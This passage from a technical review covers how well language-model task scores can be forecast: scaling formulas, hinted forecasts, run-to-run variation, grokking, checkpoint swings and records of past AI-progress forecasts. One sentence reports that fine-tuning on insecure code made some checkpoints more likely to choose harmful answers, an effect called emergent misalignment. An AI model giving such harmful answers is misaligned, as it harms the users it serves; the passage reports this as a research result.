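A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescales the score so that random guessing scores zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

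This formula gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model scores 20% and α is 0.2. The formula gives 2% and 8% with a hundredth and a tenth of the compute, and 36%, 53% and 67% with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it fitted their results, and they do not explain why it works. One possible explanation comes from the 20-token example, where the negative log of p^20 is 20 times the loss per token. If that loss falls as a power of compute, −log Q does too. This would be exact only if all the questions were equally hard.

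The team trained models with up to 17 billion weights, fitted the formula to runs with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, and compared its predictions with the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times that many operations. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two methods that first forecast the loss on the correct answer and then converted it into a score had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first stage, which the second stage amplifies.

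The title of Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, states the opposite conclusion. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that the score followed a straight line against a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or jumped. The 39% includes only tasks that fit one type of formula, so some of the others may still be predictable. For example, a task with an S-shaped curve counts as irregular here, although Krajewski and colleagues' formula could describe it.

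In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to forecast language models' task scores. The network learned from 144 training runs, each scored repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, it takes the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the language model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves that convert average loss into a score.

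The two methods had different information, so these errors are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves the true loss at every point to be forecast, which a real forecaster would not have, but not the run's own early scores. A version of the network given the early scores but no loss or probabilities still achieved about 90% of the improvement. Early scores in a run are therefore a good guide to later ones. The network's 80% forecast ranges contained 77.6% of the actual scores. It did well on models with up to 12 billion weights after learning from models with at most a billion, but it always needed the first fifth of the new run.

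A score forecast also has to specify the test conditions. Worked examples in the prompt raise scores up to a point, so Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted scores to prompt length as well as compute. They used 12 variants of two of Meta's Llama 2 models. Their formula predicted a larger Llama 2 model's scores to within about 3 points on arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation. For a small model from Google's Gemma 2 family, its prediction for the common-sense questions was 26 points too low.

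### Forecasts for tasks that small models fail

None of these methods is much use when every available model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to improve at a higher pretraining loss, meaning that weaker models can do the task, and more examples move this point further. They describe the score by

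score = B + A·max(T − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the rate of improvement and T is the loss at which improvement begins. The threshold T depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

T(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

They fitted these formulas to fine-tuned checkpoints, then reduced D, the number of fine-tuning examples, to the few in an ordinary prompt. This let them forecast when models will begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

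The team made its forecasts from checkpoints of an open model with 3 billion weights and checked them on models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one on all four tasks. The team then removed the strongest checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict. It worked at up to 4.3 times the compute of the strongest remaining checkpoint for MMLU, 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA.

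A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous. The team also predicted that Llama 2 models would start to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-weight model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, so a difference of 0.15 nats corresponds to a model more than four times as large. No Llama 2 model of that size exists to check the forecast. The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how fast.

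A newer method reaches much further. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of changing the model. They show it the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. They can also let a stronger "teacher" model, which has seen the solution, influence the choice of each token. The amount of help, H, can vary continuously from zero, and even weak models do better as it increases. The team fits one formula to all the results:

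score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. F is the score of models that cannot yet do the task, and the remaining letters, except C and H, are fitted constants. Hints and compute appear in the same sum, so one can substitute for the other at a fixed rate. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 5, showing another fifth of the solution would help as much as ten times the compute. The scores of small models with hints then follow the same curve as the scores of large models without them. Jones's work on Hex used a similar idea, with board size in place of hints.

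The team tested this on Delphi, an open series of language models trained on one data recipe with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. Without hints, these models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 operations, and the largest scores 25.9%. Using only models with up to 10^20 operations, the teacher method forecast the largest model's score, with a thousand times more compute, to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models with up to 10^22 operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

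Over several model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21-point error partly reflects a weak baseline, since a few scores near zero barely constrain a fitted curve. Fitted to two small models from the Qwen2.5 family, such a curve predicted nearly 100% on a mathematics competition where the largest model scored 12%. The 4.3-point error is more informative, but it too comes from finished models whose scores the team could look up. The main comparison also leaves out tasks that every model in a family fails, so it gives little evidence about how often a forecaster predicts an ability that never appears. On Delphi, the teacher method's average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points when the team used one random seed per budget instead of several.

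Hints also help compare models that all score near zero. On that competition, AIME, seven models had scores between 0.06% and 0.81%, and one hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as well as five ordinary attempts. But the right ranking can itself be unclear at this level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, the ranking of seven weak models by average score barely agreed with their ranking by how many questions they solved at least once in 50 attempts.

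### Why the conclusions differ

| Study | What the forecaster needs | Tasks | Furthest forecast, as a multiple of the compute used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores of smaller models, above chance | 12 benchmarks | 6.7 | 2.0 points on average |
| Hu and colleagues | The first fifth of the same run | 66 tasks | 5 | 1.99 points on average |
| Snell and colleagues | Fine-tuned checkpoints that score at chance without fine-tuning | 4 benchmarks | 1.9 to 4.3 | Threshold within 0.1 nats |
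| Van Adrichem and colleagues | Hinted scores of smaller models | GSM8K, on Delphi | 1,000 | Within 3 points |

Much of the disagreement about whether scores are predictable comes from what each study left out. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is reasonable, but it excludes the part of the curve where emergence happens. They also chose popular benchmarks and trained every model with the same recipe. Lourie, Hu and Cho kept all 46 tasks from the earlier study, including those on which the models had learned almost nothing.

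Which tasks a model performs above chance depends on its training data. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on a mixture of web pages, code and mathematics. When they trained other models on C4, a collection of web pages, the formula still fitted general-knowledge tasks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A developer's choice of training data can therefore affect which benchmarks are predictable.

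The text used to measure loss can change which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another text collection. On a test of choosing how a passage continues, the two sets of models scored about the same at equal loss on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared much better at equal loss on computer code. On a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training data looked better. The format of a test matters too. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. In a third case, no trend appeared because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

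### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss is a much better guide to task scores when the training data stays the same. Snell and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights scored similarly at the same pretraining loss, both before and after fine-tuning. This allowed the researchers to use partly trained checkpoints in place of a series of separate models.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested the idea more widely, with over 6,000 checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that the points fell on a curve:

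L_test = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

The two E terms are the irreducible losses on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) had a minor effect, as did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or no effect. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to the same loss will perform similarly on other tasks, even if the rest of their training setup differs.

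However, this evidence concerns loss on the correct answers, not the share of questions a model gets right. Mamba never beat chance on ARC Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two models with the same loss on a correct answer can still choose different answers. Snell and colleagues' result covers actual scores, but only for models with very similar recipes. Lourie and colleagues treat the correspondence between loss and ability as an assumption.

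Loss is usually a poor guide to task scores when comparing models trained on different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 models from six families on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Ranking the models by loss on web text gave an average correlation of only 0.36 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then ran each model on solutions written by stronger models and recorded 80 statistics about its predictions, such as how often the next token of the solution was among the five it rated most likely. A weighted combination of these statistics reached a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fit. This method is useful for choosing between existing models, but its weights must be fitted to models and tasks that have already been scored.

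### Tasks that get worse with scale

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern that McKenzie and colleagues described in 2023 as inverse scaling. Lourie, Hu and Cho found this pattern among the 46 tasks they examined, along with tasks on which scores change direction more than once.

An invented example shows how lower loss can lead to a worse test score. Suppose a test asks a model to complete the proverb "a bird in the hand is worth two in the" with the word "sky". A small model that barely knows the proverb may copy the requested word. A larger model knows the proverb well and writes "bush". Its loss on ordinary text is lower, because "bush" is nearly always correct there, but its score on this test is worse. An even larger model may know the proverb and also follow the instruction, so the score recovers and the curve of score against model size is U-shaped.

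Inverse scaling is sometimes predictable, since a forecaster can extend a steady decline as easily as a steady rise. It is harder to predict when the decline will reverse. In the example, a forecaster who saw only the small and middle-sized models would probably expect scores to keep falling, and could not foresee the recovery from those models' losses on ordinary text.

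## Repeated runs and checkpoints under a fixed recipe

Most curves in scaling studies show one training run at each size. Two runs of the same recipe differ if their starting weights and data order come from different random seeds. Average accuracy on ordinary test data usually varies very little between seeds, but particular skills and behaviour on unusual inputs can vary a great deal. Some skills appear and then disappear within a single run.

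### Runs that succeed or fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their seed. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one for networks that could add the longer numbers and one for networks that could not.

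When scores cluster like this, a gradual change in the success rate can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed runs score 5%. If 10% of runs succeed, the mean is 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5 = 14%. If 90% succeed, it is 86%. The mean rises steadily with the share of successes, but a developer who trains one network per size sees only scores of 5% and 95%. With five sizes and success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, about 57% of such series would show a single jump from 5% to 95%, at a size that depends on chance. Another 41% would drop from 95% to 5% at least once.

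In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But the first successes appeared suddenly at three layers, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the skill. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a developer who trained one network per size would probably overestimate the minimum size.

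On a task of counting upwards, average accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, falling and then recovering as the networks got wider. The successful runs improved throughout, and the dip came only from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Some U-shaped curves in large language models could have the same cause, though checking this would take many expensive runs.

All-or-nothing scoring, which Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors blamed for many apparent jumps, does not explain the clusters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, the results still formed two clusters.

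Because repeating a full language-model training run dozens of times would have cost too much, the team started from Qwen2.5, an open model with 0.5 billion weights. They gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the scores split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the level expected from guessing. With over 20%, every copy scored around 25% or more. The training loss, in contrast, formed a single smooth cluster. The experiment is weak evidence about how often full-scale runs split, because it imitates pretraining by resetting part of a finished model and the skill it tests is largely following a format.

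Forecasting such a skill requires estimating both the probability that a run succeeds and its score if it does. This may partly explain why van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts got so much worse with one seed per compute budget.

### Average accuracy

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. To test whether the best networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

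The networks differ mainly on borderline images, and whether a network labels one of these correctly is almost independent of whether it labels another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the networks labelled one image correctly and 60.7% labelled another correctly. If these results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Over many images, such differences largely cancel. Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, or 0.034 for the larger ImageNet collection.

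Even the amount of luck in a test score is predictable. For a network that chooses between two labels, Jordan derives

variance of test accuracy ≈ error rate / (2n)

where n is the number of test images. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 images, the standard deviation is √(0.05/20,000), or 0.16 points. The derivation assumes that if 30% of runs call an image a cat, it is a cat about 30% of the time. The formula closely matched results on 511 two-label tasks.

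Language models show similar stability. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.008 across seeds. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-weight model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% over a set of tasks.

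Networks with the same average accuracy can still answer individual questions differently. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent across seeds except in two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training. But agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If a question has four options and the networks choose each equally often, two networks at that level give the same answer about 62% of the time. More accurate networks have to agree more, since two networks each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions.

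### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on data like the training data. Such networks may behave differently on other data. When a procedure is underspecified, a good rule and a bad one fit the training data equally well, and chance can decide which the network learns. A misleading clue in the training data is a different problem. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with a new seed would probably not help, because the marks did improve its predictions.

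Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With six layers, most of the 80 networks got all sentences like this right, but some got them all wrong.

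D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in practical systems. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, from different seeds. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and made 30 copies that differed only in the final stage of training. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
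|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| The same, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet: objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary photographs and 11 points on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. BiT's extra training data raised accuracy but did not remove the variation. Jordan found a similar pattern after correcting for the limited number of test images, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of ImageNet objects, over seven times the value on photographs.

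The medical evidence is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between copies on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Two copies whose confidence scores were equally reliable on the four familiar cameras also differed clearly in reliability on the new one. Ten copies of a system for classifying skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall. This extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance for one skin type (p = 0.03) but could easily have been for another (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 among several comparisons is weak evidence.

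Developers can therefore use repeated runs to see how uncertain a prediction about new conditions is, but only if they have test data from those conditions. More data like the original test set would not reveal how the runs differ under the new conditions.

### Small changes early in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference is enough to produce a different network. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. They then averaged the weights of the two finished networks in different proportions. If both networks had settled in the same valley of the loss, these blends should work about as well as the originals. A higher loss in the blends, called a barrier, indicates that the networks ended in different valleys.

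Changing a single weight in an image network at the start of training was enough to create a barrier between the trained network and one trained without the change. Matching up their neurons did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the two networks had learned different functions rather than the same function with the neurons in a different order, although they reached similar accuracy.

The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only changes about a tenth the size of the starting weights created a barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower initial rise in the learning rate both reduced the sensitivity at the start, but even together they did not remove it. Fixing the seed therefore guarantees the same network only if every calculation is also identical, and small differences in how processors carry out the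 arithmetic can have the same effect as a new seed.

Fine-tuning usually starts from a much more stable network, but Kwok and colleagues found that more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning. Average accuracy usually barely changes between runs, but it varies more in some fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

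### Grokking

More training under a fixed recipe can also change a network suddenly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other problems barely improved until about 100,000 steps, then approached 100% near a million. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

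The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a related task, when the training set contained 25–30% of all problems, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. At that rate, cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of all problems would make the median time five to eight times as long. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and test problems rose at closer to the same time.

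Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and found that it places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles. For each possible answer c to the sum of a and b, the network computes

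cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is correct. Here w is 2πk/113 for a whole number k, called a frequency. The network combines the results for five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

This gave the team two measures of progress: the loss when the network can use only the five frequencies, and the loss when it can use everything except those five. Both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training examples, then gradually learned the general method while keeping the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, when weight decay removed those answers.

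These measures explain the jump well, but they did not predict it, because the team had to study the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

Theories of grokking have made some successful predictions in toy tasks. According to the same review, Varma and colleagues (2023) explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. From this they predicted and then confirmed "ungrokking", in which a network loses its general solution when trained further on too little data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) extrapolated measured learning times to larger prime numbers and correctly predicted that the range of network sizes that grok consistently would shrink.

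Evidence from larger models is less clear. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss on a group of training texts levelled off, scores on related benchmark questions rose, after a delay that varied by group. During the delay, different texts took increasingly similar routes through the sub-networks, and this similarity correlated strongly with benchmark scores.

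There are two reasons for caution. First, Li and colleagues grouped questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and that grouping alone makes each group's score rise sharply. Second, two quantities that both change steadily during one run will correlate even if neither causes the other. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for a similar delay in grammar, using pairs of correct and incorrect sentences.

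### Swings between checkpoints

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of OLMo3, an open family of language models. They found skills that appeared and disappeared repeatedly, unlike in the usual picture of grokking, where a skill arrives late and then stays.

In one test, the prompt contains 32 easy arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32, followed by another problem, such as 68 − 62. A model that does the arithmetic answers 6, while one that continues the pattern answers 33. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten standard datasets, including mathematics problems and general knowledge, stayed flat over the same period.

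Similar swings appeared in other tests where a tempting shortcut conflicts with the real task, such as puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In another test, the model read roughly 90 innocuous facts about Hitler that didn't name him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it identified him about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on follow-up questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. This test has only five questions per person, so the arithmetic result is more convincing. Apertus, a separate family of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, also showed swings.

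Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All scores are noisy | Ten standard datasets | Scores stayed flat |
| Right-or-wrong scoring exaggerates small changes | Compare the probabilities of the right and wrong answers | Swings remained |
| The weights jump about at every step | Train for one more step, even at a high learning rate | Probabilities hardly changed |
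| The weights oscillate around a good average | Average the weights of five checkpoints | Swings shrank but remained |
| The models had too little training | Use models trained on 9 to 90 times the data the Chinchilla rule recommends | Swings remained |
| The mix of training data changed | Use only the stage with randomly shuffled data | Swings remained |

The one-step check is narrower than the others because training on 20 billion tokens takes many steps, over which the weights could still drift slowly between two ways of answering.

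Wen and colleagues conjecture that circuits for the real task compete with simpler pattern-matching circuits for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which ones the model uses. To support this, they continued training an OLMo3-32B checkpoint on text chosen for its effect on the arithmetic test in the original run. The model kept doing the sums when trained on text that had favoured doing them, kept following the pattern when trained on text that had favoured the pattern, and swung between the two when trained on randomly chosen text. This small experiment is good evidence that the data matters, but it does not show that the circuits compete for capacity.

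A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another, so the model also does not switch between two overall states. Even between two sets of film reviews, the correlation in performance was only 0.43. Larger models were more consistent across datasets and solved the real task more often after the same number of tokens, but they had no such advantage at equal compute.

Each of these models comes from a single training run, so nobody knows whether a new seed would change when the swings occur. Repeating a run with the same data order but new starting weights would test the conjecture that recent data determines which circuits dominate. If the conjecture is right, the swings should come at about the same points in training.

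The swings also affected the results of later training. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training in mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the later one 29.8%. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment, and others slightly less likely.

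No internal measurement yet predicts which kind of checkpoint a developer has. The team tested several measures of how complex a network's solution is, using the best layer for each. The measures' average correlations with test performance were between 0.35 and 0.56, while a random measure, also using its best layer, reached 0.4.

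## Released models and the record of forecasts

Developers have released thousands of finished language models that anyone can test, many of them trained with far more compute than a typical controlled experiment uses. But their training recipes and release dates differ, so a pattern across them can have several causes.

### Summarising many scores with a few numbers

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected eight benchmark scores for each of 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, a kind of general score, accounts for nearly 80% of the variation.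 The second mainly reflects mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together, the three sums account for about 97% of the variation, so three numbers are nearly enough to reconstruct a model's eight scores.

The general score reflects some abilities much more than others. Its weight is 0.55 on school mathematics problems but 0.08 on a test of truthfulness, so a model's general score can rise a great deal without the model becoming more truthful.

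Within each family, the general score S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ·log₁₀ C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised S by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. An S-shaped curve, shared by all the families, then converts the components into a score on a new task. One family usually has only three to five model sizes, too few to trace a sharp rise in a score, but pooling the families fills in the gaps.

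Ruan and colleagues predicted how stronger models would do on tasks known for sudden jumps in performance, fitting only models weaker than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They also predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out many-step tasks as an agent, fitting only models weaker than GPT-3.5. Both predictions extrapolate to stronger models, but they require the stronger model's own scores on standard tests. To forecast from a compute budget alone, a developer needs θ and ν, which it can learn only by training several models in the family. The straight lines are also weaker evidence than they look, since the almost perfect fit for Llama 2, for example, rests on just three model sizes.

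### A ceiling for each compute budget

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given budget if the later training goes well. They gathered about 5,000 existing test results for openly released models and tested over 2,000 more models themselves. Most of these are fine-tuned versions of a much smaller number of base models. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve that 98% of models at any given compute should fall below:

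q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·z)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's training compute, σ is the same S-shaped function as before, and y₀, L, a and b are fitted constants. The constant b must be at least zero so that the curve never falls. To place the curve near the top of the scores, the fit penalises a point above it 49 times as heavily as a point the same distance below. Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile over the single best score because every family has a few outliers.

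They then split the models by date into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve on each period and tested it on the next. If the curve still holds, 2% of the new models should score above it. The share stayed within two percentage points of 2% on four benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), BBH (a mixture of reasoning puzzles) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories).

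That test hardly detects a ceiling that is too high, because the share of models above it cannot fall below zero. The share is then off by at most two percentage points, so even a line at a perfect score for every budget would pass. Zhang and colleagues also report the penalty used in fitting, which does rise when the ceiling is too high. It stayed steady on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the penalty on new models was 21% lower than for a flat line that ignores compute, so knowing the budget helps, though by less than one might expect.

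Each of the three test periods lasts only three months, and each test covers only compute levels that also appear in the period before it. The tests therefore measure whether the same amount of compute still produces the same score, but not what score more compute would produce. A check over a longer period used the newly tested models, which developers released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the old curves still lay above the best of the new scores.

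The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. More of the newer models beat the old ceiling than the curve allowed, mostly those with large budgets. In a separate fit that used the number of weights and the release date, the ceiling for a 13-billion-weight model rose from 3% to 94% on this benchmark between the start and end of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of both increases probably comes from compute, because developers now train models of this size on much more text. But the larger rise in mathematics fits the other evidence that training methods improved there. The ceiling also moved on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions, but less.

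### Why a ceiling can be steadier than an average

The average score at a given budget depends on which models people happen to release. Suppose half the models at some budget come from a good recipe and score around 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while the rest score around 30%. The average is 45% and the 98th percentile is about 65%. If hobbyists then release many more weak models, so that the good recipe accounts for only a fifth of the total, the average drops to 36%. The 98th percentile drops by less than 2 points, because the good recipe still supplies all the top scores. Models from a better recipe would raise the 98th percentile.

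Zhang and colleagues found that base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, while the best fine-tuned results rose much more consistently with compute. Base models were already close to those results on MMLU-Pro but far below them on mathematics and instruction following, so scores in those two areas depend more on what developers do after pretraining.

None of this shows that compute alone causes the higher ceilings. Developers with large budgets also tend to have better data and more skilled staff. Thousands of the fine-tuned models are built from a few base models, so the sample contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests. The true ceiling at a particular budget may also be higher than the curve if no talented developer has worked at that budget.

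Models may also have seen the test questions in training. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with scores on an older set of problems. Models released after the competition did slightly better on it than expected from their scores on the older problems. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15, from 90 models), though a modest effect remains possible.

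### Forecasts of the whole field

A ceiling curve takes the budget as given. People who forecast AI progress usually name a date instead, so they must guess what budgets and methods developers will have by then.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compares 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. He concludes that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, that AI researchers also underestimated it, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. His own forecasts, made for a forecasting panel from August 2025, were more optimistic than most. Three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and the other two, on mathematics and programming benchmarks, far exceeded them.

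Forecasts in an earlier survey were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The medians were nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers, and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but were 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench.

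| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survey respondent | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Median survey respondent | OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
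| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | AI solves an important open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Hundreds solved by October 2026 |

The survey respondents expected higher scores on FrontierMath in 2025 than Todd later expected for 2026. A forecaster's accuracy on one benchmark in one year is therefore weak evidence of skill. A single burst of progress in mathematics and programming could account for several of the misses in the table, so they are not independent. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

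Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast a pace midway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. On an S-shaped curve, moving from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it appears.

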